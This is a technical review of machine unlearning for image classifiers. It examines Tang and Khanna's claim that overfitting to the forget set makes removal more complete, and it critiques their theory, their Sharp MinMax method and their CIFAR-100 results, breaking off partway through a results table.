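# Deliberate overfitting to the forget set as a way to remove specific training data from a model

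## What it means to remove data from a trained model, and what overfitting means here

Machine unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on a chosen part of its data. A developer may want to do this because a person invokes the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, or because a copyright holder objects. The developer may also find that some training images are mislabeled or that someone has planted poisoned samples among them. Much of the research uses image classifiers, networks that give a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list, and the definitions are easiest to state for them.

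### Why deleting the record is not enough

Deleting a record from the database does not change a model already trained on it. Training a neural network repeatedly makes small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a small batch of examples each time. Those changes remain after the record is deleted, and outsiders can exploit them. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy risk. An attacker who can tell that a certain person's record was in the training data may learn something about that person's financial history. In this kind of attack, called membership inference, the attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data.

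A model's owner could log every change to the weights during training and later subtract the changes that came from the unwanted examples. Graves and colleagues tried this and noted why it is only approximate. Suppose training uses three batches in order, b0, b1 and b2. The change from b2 depends on the weights at that moment, which b1 has already altered. Subtracting b1's change therefore leaves b1's influence on the b2 change, so the resulting weights differ from those of a model trained only on b0 and b2. The problem compounds over thousands of batches, and nobody has a way to trace one example's effect through a deep network exactly and with little computation.

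The reliable way to remove data from a trained model is to discard the model and train a new one without that data. The *forget set* is the training examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is all the other training examples. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the usual standard for correct removal, though this standard is contested.

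Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues therefore compare distributions of models in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024). An unlearning method satisfies their definition with parameters ε and δ if, for every set B of possible models, the probability that the method produces a model in B is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. *Exact unlearning* is the case where ε and δ are both zero, so the two distributions are identical.

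For neural networks, the only known exact methods involve some retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a method called SISA that reduces the computation needed. The owner splits the data into separate shards, trains one model per shard with no exchange between them, and combines their answers. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the models whose shards held it. The drawback is that the owner has to adopt this unusual way of training before any deletion request arrives.

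*Approximate unlearning* covers all other methods, which start from the finished model and adjust its weights using a small fraction of the compute that retraining takes. For most of these methods, nobody can state ε and δ, so researchers instead measure quantities such as accuracy on the forget set or the success of membership inference.

A model retrained without the forget set usually still classifies most of it correctly, because the remaining training data contains similar examples. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed a hundred images of one class and retrained. The new model got only 15.3% of those images wrong on a dataset of celebrity faces and 19.3% wrong on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The error reached 100% only when the forget set was an entire class. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*,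 Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue that whether a high error on the forget set is desirable depends on the purpose. If the goal is to remove a bias, the model should never give the old answer. If the goal is privacy, the error should be only as high as the retrained model's, because a conspicuous failure can itself reveal that somebody asked for deletion.

### Overfitting and memorisation

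A model overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it does well on its training examples for reasons that do not carry over to new ones. This produces a gap between training and test accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that modern networks typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training data, while test accuracy is often between 50 and 80%. The same algorithms reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, even when the labels are random. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must be memorizing them.

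Feldman gave this storing of answers a formal measure, the *memorisation score*. For a training algorithm, a dataset S and an example i in it:

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S labels i correctly] − Pr[a model trained on S without i labels i correctly]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. If models label an example correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training data and 20% of the time when it was not, the example's score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the rates might be 98% and 97%, a score of 0.01, because models can learn to label it from the other cat pictures. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

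Computing the score directly is impractical because it requires many training runs with each example left out. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of models (2,000 for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, the hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10), each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and pictures that were only unusual. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random subset of the same size, so they were useful for training. Feldman's explanation is that a single example of a rare kind isn't enough to determine whether more of that kind will turn up later, so the best policy for a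 training algorithm is to memorise all such examples, including the useless ones.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how accurately a network can reproduce randomly assigned labels. It finds no correlation with Feldman's scores on CIFAR-100 and concludes that the Feldman score really measures generalisation. That may well be right, but the score is still useful for unlearning. The second term in its formula is how a retrained model would perform on an example if that example were the whole forget set, so the score measures how much unlearning has to change the model's performance on it. Consistent with this, when Zhao and colleagues built forget sets from the least memorised examples, the original model already resembled the retrained one without any unlearning, but it differed greatly when they used the most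 memorised examples. Each score covers the removal of a single example, though, while a forget set of several thousand is removed all at once. If two of those examples resemble each other, retraining may hurt accuracy on both by more than either score predicts.

### Three things the word can mean

In the debate about unlearning, "overfitting" can refer to three different things that are easily confused. A bird classifier's training data might include one photograph of a heron taken from directly above, and no other image like it.

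The original model may have *memorised* the photograph, meaning that it classifies the image as "heron" only because that file was in the training data. The memorisation score measures this in the original model, before any unlearning.

When somebody asks for the photograph to be removed, the unlearning step trains the model to get that photograph wrong. The model can do this broadly, by getting worse at herons or at anything photographed from above, or narrowly, by changing its answer for that one file and hardly anything else. *Overfitting to the forget set* is the narrow outcome, in which the model fits the forgetting objective so closely to the exact forget examples that the change does not carry over to other inputs. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, claim that this overfitting, when confined to part of the model, can make removal more complete.

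A third procedure trains a copy of the model on the heron photograph until the copy has memorised it more strongly than the original did. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's estimates how memorising the photograph changes the weights, and the owner subtracts this difference from the original's weights. The copy overfits in the ordinary sense, but the owner never deploys it.

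The overfitted copy becomes more certain of "heron", while the unlearning step pushes the model away from it. Evidence on one point also does not settle another. For example, the fact that highly memorised examples are hard to remove does not by itself show whether the removal should be narrow.

### Training a model to be wrong

The simplest way to train a model to be wrong on the forget set is *gradient ascent*. The gradient is the direction in which the loss (a measure of how bad the model's answers are) rises fastest. Ordinary training steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss, while gradient ascent steps along the gradient to raise the loss on the forget set. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) calls it "arguably the most popular heuristic" in the field and notes reports of serious damage to the model's general performance.

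Gradient ascent damages the model partly because it has no natural stopping point. The usual loss for classifiers is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label. This loss is about 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 4.6 at p = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) also points out that nothing in ascent's objective protects what the model should keep.

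The standard repair is to train on both sets at once, with opposite signs:

L(w) = α × (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the forget set)

Here w is the network's weights, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. Minimising L lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues call this method NegGrad+ and reserve NegGrad for plain gradient ascent, but Tang and Khanna call the combined version NegGrad, which is the meaning used here.

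Kurmanji and colleagues warn that small values of alpha make the loss explode. As a rule of thumb, Tang and Khanna scale alpha with the retain set's share of the training data. If the forget set is 5% of the data and alpha is 0.95, every example has the same weight once the loss is averaged over each set, with the sign flipped for forget examples. Kurmanji and colleagues used 0.95 in their small experiments, where the forget set was 5% of the data. In their larger experiments they used values up to 0.9999, even when removing a tenth of the data, which gave each forget example about a thousandth of the weight of a retain example.

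*Random relabelling* avoids the runaway loss by giving the forget examples randomly chosen wrong labels and training the model for a few more steps. Golatkar and colleagues tested it as a baseline, and Graves and colleagues later proposed it as a method. Tang and Khanna use a version that draws new labels in every pass over the data. Because the labels keep changing, the model can do no better than guess, whereas gradient ascent trains it to get the forget examples wrong.

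### Flat and sharp minima

The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves the weights toward a low point, or minimum. A minimum is *flat* if small changes to the weights keep the loss low, and *sharp* if small changes can raise it steeply.

A toy case with one weight shows the difference between a flat valley and a sharp one. Moving the weight a distance d from the bottom raises the loss from zero to 0.5d² in the flat valley and 50d² in the sharp one. At a distance of 0.1, the loss is 0.005 in the flat valley and 0.5 in the sharp one. Nothing in ordinary training favors either valley, since both have zero loss at the bottom.

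*Sharpness-aware minimization*, or SAM, does. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replace the loss at the current weights with the worst loss in a small ball around them:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all shifts ε no longer than ρ

The radius ρ (rho) is a setting; they found 0.05 a solid default. This worst-case loss is the same as the ordinary loss plus a sharpness term, max L(w + ε) − L(w), which says how much a small shift can hurt. Finding the true worst shift would be expensive, so each step of SAM approximates it:

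1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ along it, uphill, to a nearby point where the loss is higher.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

SAM therefore computes two gradients per step, where ordinary training computes one. Foret and colleagues used it to cut the test error of one CIFAR-10 network from 2.2% to 1.6%. When some training labels were wrong, SAM also worked about as well as methods designed for that problem, which suggests that it limits memorisation of wrong labels. *Sharpness maximization* instead looks for weights where small shifts change the loss steeply.

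### Why overfitting worries people in unlearning

Overfitting to the forget set can harm the model's performance on other data, because all examples share the same weights. When Kurmanji and colleagues trained a model to move away from its original outputs on the forget set alone, performance fell on the forget set, as intended, but also on the retain set. Zhao and colleagues suggest how this happens with relabelling. If a forget example and a retain example have similar internal representations, training the model to put the first in a wrong class also pushes the second towards that class. In their experiments, relabelling did very poorly when the two sets' representations overlapped heavily, which they call *entanglement*.

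Strictly speaking, though, this is the opposite of overfitting to the forget set, because the change carried over to other inputs. The worry conflates the strength of the unlearning step with how far its effect spreads. Much of the case for deliberate overfitting depends on whether a strong unlearning step can have an effect that stays confined to the forget set, which is an empirical question.

The other worry is that the model's outputs change while the information stays in its weights. Golatkar and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on the forgotten data and measured how long they took to relearn it. After gradient ascent or random relabelling, the models relearned the data very quickly, which suggests that little of the information had been removed.

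In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed a whole class from a CIFAR-10 model and then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the network's internal features. After random relabelling, the model's own accuracy on the removed class was zero, but the probe's was 92.5%, close to the 94.0% it reached on the original model. The probe also reached 77.4% on a retrained model that never saw the class, so features learned from other classes evidently account for much of its accuracy. Only the excess over the retrained model can count as a trace of the removed data. Relabelling left an excess of about 15 points, while NegGrad left none, with a probe accuracy of 67.1%. With one class of CIFAR-100, even relabelling came out below the retrained model, at 79.0% against 85.2%. The evidence for brittleness in the features is therefore real but varies with the method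 and dataset. It also comes from removing entire classes, where the forgetting has to be broad, and does not settle what happens when the forget set consists of scattered individual examples.

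## The argument that overfitting to the forget set can make removal more complete

Tang and Khanna study how to remove individual examples. They first analyze NegGrad mathematically in a small artificial network, comparing SAM with ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They then observe, on real photographs, that NegGrad leaves lower accuracy on the forget set with SGD than with SAM. From these two results they infer that overfitting can help to remove exact examples. The analysis usefully gives "overfitting to the forget set" a precise meaning, but it supports the inference less than it first seems to.

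### One shared signal and private noise

The artificial setting has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each image consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. One patch, in a random position, holds the signal, which is a fixed vector φ for class +1 and −φ for class −1. Every other patch holds the noise vector ξ_i, which is drawn separately for each image from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ_p. For the heron photograph, φ would correspond to whatever makes herons recognisable, and ξ_i to the incidental details of that one file.

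The first layer of the network has m filters for each class. Each filter is a list of d weights, w. The network multiplies each weight by the matching entry of a patch and adds up the products. The filter outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The second layer, which is fixed, averages the outputs of the filters for class +1 and subtracts the average for class −1. The sign of the result is the prediction.

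Training moves a filter only along vectors that occur in the training images. The weights of a filter for class j therefore always have the form

w = w₀ + j · κ · φ/‖φ‖² + (1/(P − 1)) · Σ ζ_i · ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

where w₀ is the random starting point, ‖ ‖ means length, and the sum runs over the training images. The coefficient κ (kappa) tracks how much the filter has learned of the signal, and ζ_i (zeta) tracks how much it has learned of the noise in image i. A large κ helps with every image. A large ζ_i helps with image i and essentially nothing else, so it amounts to memorisation in a pure form.

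The two kinds of learning separate this cleanly because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two independent noise vectors with d entries is typically about 1/√d of the squared length of either, or 1% when d is 10,000. Changing what a filter has stored about one image's noise therefore hardly affects its response to another's. The setting thus assumes that memorised details are specific to each image. Tang and Khanna acknowledge part of this when they note that their framework leaves out overlap between the forget set and the retain set, which can occur when a random split separates two similar pictures.

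The decomposition also suggests a definition of perfect removal, although Tang and Khanna do not state one in these terms. A model retrained on the retain set alone has no term in its weights for the noise of a forget image, because it never trained on that image. Perfect removal would therefore return ζ_i to zero for every forget image and leave κ roughly at the retrained model's value.

### When memorised noise does no harm

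A large enough network can fit its training images perfectly, noise included, and still do well on new ones. This is *benign overfitting*. When the memorised noise spoils predictions on new images, the overfitting is harmful. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) worked out when each occurs in a network of this type. Earlier analyses had relied on smoother rules than ReLU. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, extended the result to training in small batches. With n training images, SGD overfits benignly if the signal is strong enough:

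‖φ‖ ≥ C₁ · P · σ_p · (d/n)^(1/4)

If the signal is below a similar threshold with a different constant, the test error stays at least ten percentage points above the best achievable. The required signal strength changes slowly because of the fourth root. Multiplying the number of dimensions by sixteen only doubles it, and multiplying the number of images by sixteen only halves it. The constants are unspecified, so nobody can check the condition for a real dataset.

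Chen and colleagues also proved that training the network with SAM first and then with SGD nearly removes the dependence on d. The signal then only has to exceed a fixed level, apart from logarithmic factors. They illustrated the difference on synthetic data with 20 training images and between 1,000 and 20,000 dimensions.

The proofs assume that d is at least on the order of n². With 20 images, n² is 400, and the synthetic data easily meet this condition. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, n² is 2.5 billion, but d is only 3,072, the number of values in each image. The theory therefore guarantees nothing about a real image classifier, though it can suggest mechanisms to look for in one.

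### Why SAM stops suppressing noise on the forget set

SAM's advantage comes from ReLU, which lets a filter learn from a patch only while its response to that patch is positive. Otherwise the filter outputs zero and its gradient is zero. SGD computes the response at the current weights, while SAM computes it after moving the weights in the direction that increases the loss.

When a filter for class +1 responds positively to the noise in a training image of that class, the response helps the network label the image correctly, so SAM's step uphill in the loss weakens it. Chen and colleagues show that, with a suitable step length, the response falls below zero. The filter is then inactive for that patch, and SAM's update does not fit it to the noise. Over the first phase of training, this keeps the noise coefficients below a constant, whereas the corresponding bound for SGD grows with the logarithm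 of d. The signal coefficient still grows to a useful size.

Tang and Khanna's Lemma 3.1 describes what happens with NegGrad's loss. The uphill move still switches the filter off for a retain image. A forget image enters the loss with a minus sign, so moving uphill makes the model label it more correctly and strengthens the filter's response to its noise, which keeps the filter on. As an invented example, suppose the response is 0.2 for both images and alpha is 0.99. The uphill move might change the response to the retain image by −0.297, which turns the filter off, and the response to the forget image by +0.003, which leaves it on.

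SAM limits how much the network memorises the details of individual examples in the retain set, but it fits those in the forget set much as SGD does. Under SAM, the noise learned from the retain set stays below a constant, while the noise learned from the forget set can grow with log d under either optimiser.

Tang and Khanna write that a retain image lowers its own class's noise coefficient and a forget image raises it, but their update rule implies the reverse, because the derivative of the loss is negative. A retain image raises the coefficient, which is ordinary memorisation, and a forget image lowers it, which undoes memorisation. This reading makes the lemma more favourable to unlearning. If SAM had kept switching the filters off, gradient ascent could not have reached what those filters had stored about the forget images. It would have had to work largely through the shared signal,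 which would have harmed performance on every other image.

However, the update rule does not stop the coefficient at zero. Ascent can continue past where a retrained model would be, until the opposite class's filters respond to the image's noise and push the model toward the wrong answer.

### How much weight the retain set needs

Forget images also contain φ, so ascent on them erodes the shared signal. Tang and Khanna ask how large alpha must be for κ to keep growing anyway. Each step uses equally many images from both sets, and one epoch is a full pass through the retain set. The smaller forget set therefore repeats |R|/|F| times per epoch, where |R| and |F| are the sizes of the retain and forget sets. The growth of κ over an epoch is proportional to

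α · G_R − (1 − α) · (|R|/|F|) · G_F

Here G_R is the total pull towards the signal from one pass over the retain set, and G_F is the total pull away from it in one pass over the forget set. Tang and Khanna take the two totals to be equal on average. The growth is then non-negative if α ≥ (1 − α) · |R|/|F|, which rearranges to

α ≥ |R| / (|R| + |F|)

With 3,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 images to forget, the threshold is 47,000/50,000 = 0.94. Tang and Khanna used 0.99.

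The assumption that the totals are equal is hard to justify, because G_R covers 47,000 images and G_F covers 3,000. If the *average* image pulled equally hard in both sets, G_R would be almost 16 times G_F, which would exactly cancel the repetition and make the threshold 0.5.

In practice, the formula can set the threshold too low. When Tang and Khanna lowered alpha step by step on CIFAR-100, performance began to fail before alpha reached the threshold. They conclude that alpha must depend on signal strength as well as on the sizes of the two sets. A simpler explanation may be that the images do not pull equally hard. An image's pull in this network is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the margin by which the network's output supports the right label. A retain image with z = 5 has a pull of 0.0067. A forget image that ascent has driven to z = −5 has a pull of 0.993, about 148 times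 as strong, and balancing the two takes an alpha of 0.993. The formula is a reasonable starting point for tuning, but it does not guarantee that the retain set is safe.

Tang and Khanna also argue (in Lemma 3.4) that SAM tolerates a smaller alpha than SGD because it learns the signal faster. The same experiment supports this, since the models trained and unlearned with SGD collapsed first as alpha fell. However, their estimate of this advantage cannot be right in general. They say the ratio of the two alphas is proportional to ‖φ‖², which can be arbitrarily large, but both alphas lie between 0.5 and 1, so neither can be more than twice the other.

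### What the theorems bound

Theorems 3.2 and 3.3 concern the test error after NegGrad, with SGD and SAM respectively. Both assume that alpha is at or above the threshold. Write β for the retain set's share of the data, 0.94 in the example. Tang and Khanna split the test error into two parts:

test error = β · (error on images like the retain set) + (1 − β) · (error on images like the forget set)

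With SGD, if the signal meets the benign-overfitting condition, the test error becomes very small as β approaches 1 and the forget set becomes a negligible part of the data. If the signal is too weak, the error stays at 0.1 or more in the same limit. With SAM, the error becomes small in both cases, provided the signal exceeds a fixed level. When the signal is weak but above that level, SAM's overfitting is harmful on the forget set but not on the retain set.

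These results provide almost no evidence about removal. As β approaches 1, the weight of the forget term goes to zero, leaving essentially the older result about learning from the retain set. According to the proof for the strong-signal case, the network labels nearly all new images "like the retain set" correctly and nearly all those "like the forget set" wrongly. But both sets are drawn from one distribution with the same φ, so nothing about a new image places it in either group, and the two statements cannot both be true of new images. They could both be true of the actual training images, on which Tang and Khanna measure accuracy in practice, but showing that would need a different proof.

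A theorem about removal would have to compare the unlearned weights with a solution for the reduced dataset. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) contains such a theorem. It starts from weights that nearly satisfy the optimality conditions for classifying every training point correctly by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. After one gradient ascent step of a suitable size on a single point, the rescaled weights nearly satisfy the same conditions for the dataset without that point. The extra error terms have the number of training points in the denominator. The theorem covers only one such step on one point and doesn't involve overfitting. Tang and Khanna prove nothing comparable for a network that has overfitted to its forget set.

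### From the theory to the claim

The case for overfitting therefore depends on the experiments. Tang and Khanna trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-100, then ran NegGrad for ten epochs with different optimisers. One forget set held the 3,000 images with the highest memorisation scores, and another held the 3,000 with scores closest to 0.5. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) adjusts SAM's uphill move to the scale of the weights. The figures below are percentage accuracies for a model originally trained with SGD.

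| Optimiser during NegGrad | High scores: retain | High scores: forget | High scores: test | Middle scores: retain | Middle scores: forget | Middle scores: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 92.9 | 12.9 | 68.2 | 93.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| ASAM, radius 0.1 | 93.7 | 13.5 | 67.7 | 94.1 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| ASAM, radius 1.0 | 96.7 | 15.4 | 70.0 | 96.8 | 69.5 | 69.8 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 98.6 | 19.0 | 72.8 | 98.9 | 80.1 | 72.2 |

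After unlearning, accuracy on the highly memorised forget set is 12.9% with SGD and 19.0% with SAM. On ImageNet, the figures are 25.1% and 29.9%. Tang and Khanna interpret this as SGD forgetting more effectively because it overfits more. They accept that overfitting harms generalisation, but argue that when exact samples must be removed for legal or contractual reasons, a model's tendency to overfit "can actually enhance its unlearning of those exact points". When the goal is to forget an abstract concept, they still want the forgetting to generalise.

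The distinction between samples and concepts makes sense in the artificial network. A concept corresponds to φ, and forgetting it has to change the answer for every image that contains it. A sample's contribution beyond the concept is its ξ_i, which appears in no other image, so there is nothing for the forgetting to generalise to. Real photographs do not separate as cleanly into φ and ξ_i, but forgetting a sample and forgetting a concept are still clearly different goals, and a method that suits one may well be wrong for the other.

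Lower forget accuracy also brought the model closer to a retrained one here, which supports the claim. Tang and Khanna's combined scores imply that a retrained model gets about 3% of the highly memorised images right and about 57.5% of the middle group. SGD came closer to both figures than SAM did. They also used KLoM, which measures how far the distribution of a model's output margins is from that of retrained models, so lower is better. On the highly memorised forget set, SGD scored 0.129 and SAM 0.138. The gap was wider on the middle group, at 0.122 against 0.159. SAM came closer only on the least memorised images, where it scored 0.016 against SGD's 0.028.

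### Whether overfitting explains the gap

SGD did worse on everything else too. On the run with highly memorised images, it ended 6.1 points below SAM on the forget set, 5.6 points below on the retain set and 4.7 points below on the test set. The original model's test accuracy was 77.2%, so NegGrad with SGD lowered it by about nine points and NegGrad with SAM by about four. An unlearning step that damaged the whole model would produce similar figures. Retain and forget accuracy rise together with each row down the table, which could mean that the four optimisers are just at different points on one trade-off between forgetting and preserving.

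The middle group is harder to explain this way. Its forget accuracy differs by almost 20 points and the other two accuracies by about six, so some selectivity seems likely. But a model can also easily be pushed into misclassifying images with middling memorisation scores, so general damage would affect them more than the average retain image. The least memorised forget set shows how large the effect of such differences between images can be. After NegGrad with SGD, accuracy was 97.8% on the images the model was supposed to forget and 91.1% on those it was supposed to keep.

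The result also does not match Tang and Khanna's analysis as they say it does. They say that SGD overfits more to the forget set in the analysis, but in Lemma 3.1 SAM fits the forget set's noise about as much as SGD does, and the bounds on that noise are of the same order for both. The optimisers differ in how they treat the retain set, where SAM suppresses noise and learns the signal better. Forget images also contain the signal, so a model that has learned it better will classify more of them correctly. SAM's higher forget accuracy could come from this shared knowledge rather than from weaker unlearning of private details.

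Tang and Khanna's visualizations of the network's internal features also suggest spillover onto the retain set. After NegGrad, the retain images of a class were more widely scattered with SGD than with SAM, which they take as a sign of overfitting. If so, the overfitting extends beyond the forget set, but their claim needs it to be confined there.

The membership inference results do not help decide between these explanations. Tang and Khanna report an attack score on the forget set, where lower is supposed to mean better unlearning. NegGrad scores 86.9 with SGD and 84.5 with ASAM at radius 1.0, which they count as an improvement. However, the corresponding forget accuracies are 12.9% and 15.4%, so each pair adds up to almost exactly 100, as does random relabelling's score of 90.8 with its forget accuracy of 9.2%. The score is evidently close to the percentage of forget images that the model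 gets wrong. The same measurement is therefore used as evidence for SGD in the argument about overfitting and against it in the privacy comparison.

A cleaner test would tune alpha separately for SGD and SAM until both had the same retain accuracy, and then compare their results on the forget set. It would also track accuracy on a group of retain images with the same memorisation scores as the forget images. If accuracy fell on both groups, the cause would be general damage, whereas a fall on the forget images alone would mean the unlearning was as narrow as the claim requires. Tang and Khanna ran neither check, but their next step, Sharp MinMax, addresses the damage by confining the overfitting to a selected part of the weights and using SAM to protect the rest.

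## Sharp MinMax: how it works and what its experiments found

NegGrad updates the same weights with gradients from the retain set and the forget set at every step, and the two gradients partly cancel. Sharp MinMax uses separate weights for each set. Tang and Khanna train one part of the network on the retain set with SAM, which favors flatness. They train the other part to raise the loss on the forget set, and there they favor sharpness.

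### How the method splits the weights

One pass over the forget set decides which part each weight belongs to:

1. For each weight, add up the gradients of the loss over all the forget images.
2. Drop the signs and rank all the network's weights by the result.
3. Put a fixed share of the weights into the forget part and the others into the retain part.

The forget part gets 30% of the weights for CIFAR-100 and 5% for ImageNet. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so even 5% is more than a million. The network is very large for a dataset the size of CIFAR-100, and Tang and Khanna reason that the forget and retain sets therefore depend on fewer of the same weights there, which leaves room for a larger forget part. The method adds up each weight's scores across the forget images before removing the signs, so a weight that matters a lot to two images, but in opposite directions, can rank as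 unimportant.

Each training step then uses one batch from each set:

1. Make SAM's uphill move for α times the retain loss and compute the gradient there.
2. Set this gradient to zero for the forget part, go back to the starting weights and take a downhill step.
3. Compute the gradient of −(1 − α) times the forget loss, shift the weights as in SAM, and compute the gradient again.
4. Set this gradient to zero for the retain part, go back and take a step.

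Each weight is now updated using only one of the two sets, so alpha only sets how fast each part of the model changes. In NegGrad, alpha balances the two sets' gradients on every weight. The split also affects SAM's uphill move. SAM rescales that move to a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the forget set gets a full-length move of its own. In NegGrad with an alpha of 0.99, the two sets share one move, and the forget set's gradient has a weighting of only 0.01 in it.

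Each set can change only its own part of the weights, but every image passes through the whole network, so raising the forget loss in one part can alter the output for any image. The retain set has some protection because its gradient passes through the whole network, including the altered forget part, so the retain part can learn to compensate.

### Which weights go into the forget part

Tang and Khanna contradict themselves about which weights receive the forget update. In their discussion of the results, they write that the method confines overfitting to the weights "most salient" to the forget set, and in their implementation notes they select the weights with the highest gradients. But their pseudocode applies the forget update to the weights whose gradients are *below* the cutoff. According to a comment in the pseudocode, a setting of 0.1 means the bottom 10%.

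The pseudocode and the prose describe quite different methods. A small change to a weight alters the forget loss by roughly the gradient times the size of the change, so gradient ascent initially has the least effect through the weights with the smallest gradients. If those weights make up the forget part, the weights that matter most to the forget images end up in the retain part, where SAM trains them on the retain set alone. Some of the forgetting might then come from this ordinary further training rather than from overfitting.

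Choosing insensitive weights could make sense. *Sharpness-aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also updates only a subset of weights, and it picks those in wide, flat areas of the loss landscape, but it judges flatness by the curvature of the training loss, not by gradients on the forget set. Tang and Khanna's reasoning about overlap between the two sets makes sense only if the forget part holds the salient weights, so they probably intended what their prose describes.

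### Whether the forgetting is sharp or flat

The second inconsistency matters more, because it concerns whether the method does what its name promises. Tang and Khanna define sharpness maximization by subtracting SAM's sharpness term from the loss instead of adding it:

minimise over w: L(w) − [max L(w + ε) − L(w)]

For the forget part, L is the forget loss with a minus sign. Writing F for the forget loss itself, the two possible objectives are:

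- sharpness maximization: maximise 2F(w) − min F(w + ε)
- ordinary SAM: maximise min F(w + ε)

The minimum is over small shifts of the weights. Suppose two settings of the weights both give a forget loss of 4, and small shifts can lower it to 3.5 near the first setting and to 1 near the second. Sharpness maximization scores them 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 and 8 − 1 = 7, so it favors the second. SAM scores them 3.5 and 1, so it favors the first, where the forgetting holds up better under small changes to the weights.

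In the pseudocode, the forget step negates the loss, makes SAM's first move, computes a new gradient and passes it to the optimiser for the second move. With an ordinary SAM optimiser, this procedure seeks flat forgetting. Sharpness maximization instead uses twice the gradient at the starting weights minus the gradient at the shifted ones, but the pseudocode clears the first gradient after the shift. The forget part may have a special optimiser that stores that gradient, since a comment labels the last line "sharp max" and Tang and Khanna mention two separate optimisers. The paper does not show one, so answering this question and the one about the mask requires checking their released code.

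Their measurements of the loss surface do not show the expected sharpness. They shifted the weights and counted how often the loss stayed close to its original value. They report that after Sharp MinMax the surface was flatter with SAM than with SGD, on both the highly memorised forget set and the test set. The measurement covers the whole network, and SAM had deliberately flattened most of it, so it could hide sharpness in the part used for forgetting. Still, nobody has shown directly that the method makes forgetting sharp.

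If the forgetting is flat, the good results below would support the argument against overfitting. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) apply ordinary SAM to unlearning in language models because they want forgetting that is hard to undo.

### How the score works

Tang and Khanna rank methods by a "tug-of-war" score, ToW, which Zhao and colleagues had used before them. Let R, F and T now stand for the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and R*, F* and T* for the retrained model's. Then

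ToW = [1 − (R* − R)] × [1 − (F − F*)] × [1 − (T* − T)]

A model that matches the retrained one on all three sets scores 1, or 100 in the percentages used here. Zhao and colleagues take the absolute value of each difference, but Tang and Khanna keep the sign, so a model can score above 100 by doing better than the retrained model on the retain or test set, or worse on the forget set.

A model that has unlearned nothing gets nearly all its training images right, so its score is close to the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. On CIFAR-100, it would therefore score about 3 on the highly memorised images, 59 on the middle group and 101 on the weakly memorised ones. On the weakly memorised set, a method can only lose points by damaging the model.

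### Results on images the model had memorised

The main experiments use the CIFAR-100 set-up described above and a similar ImageNet set-up in which each forget set has 60,000 images. Unlearning takes ten epochs, compared with 200 epochs of original training on CIFAR-100 and 150 on ImageNet. Tang and Khanna ran the unlearning with three random seeds but kept the original model, the retrained model and the masks fixed, so the spread they report doesn't include variation from those sources.

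The next table gives results for unlearning the highly memorised CIFAR-100 images from the model trained with SGD. In the first row, both parts of the network use plain SGD, so the split is the only change from NegGrad.

| Optimiser | NegGrad: ToW | Sharp MinMax: ToW | Sharp MinMax: retain | Sharp MinMax: forget | Sharp MinMax: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.3 | 70.8 | 92.3 | 20.8 | 67.9 |
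| ASAM, radius 0.1 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 89.6 | 6.1 | 65.6 |
| ASAM, radius 1.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 92.1 | 6.5 | 67.2 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 81.3 | 90.6 | 97.4 | 7.1 | 71.6 |

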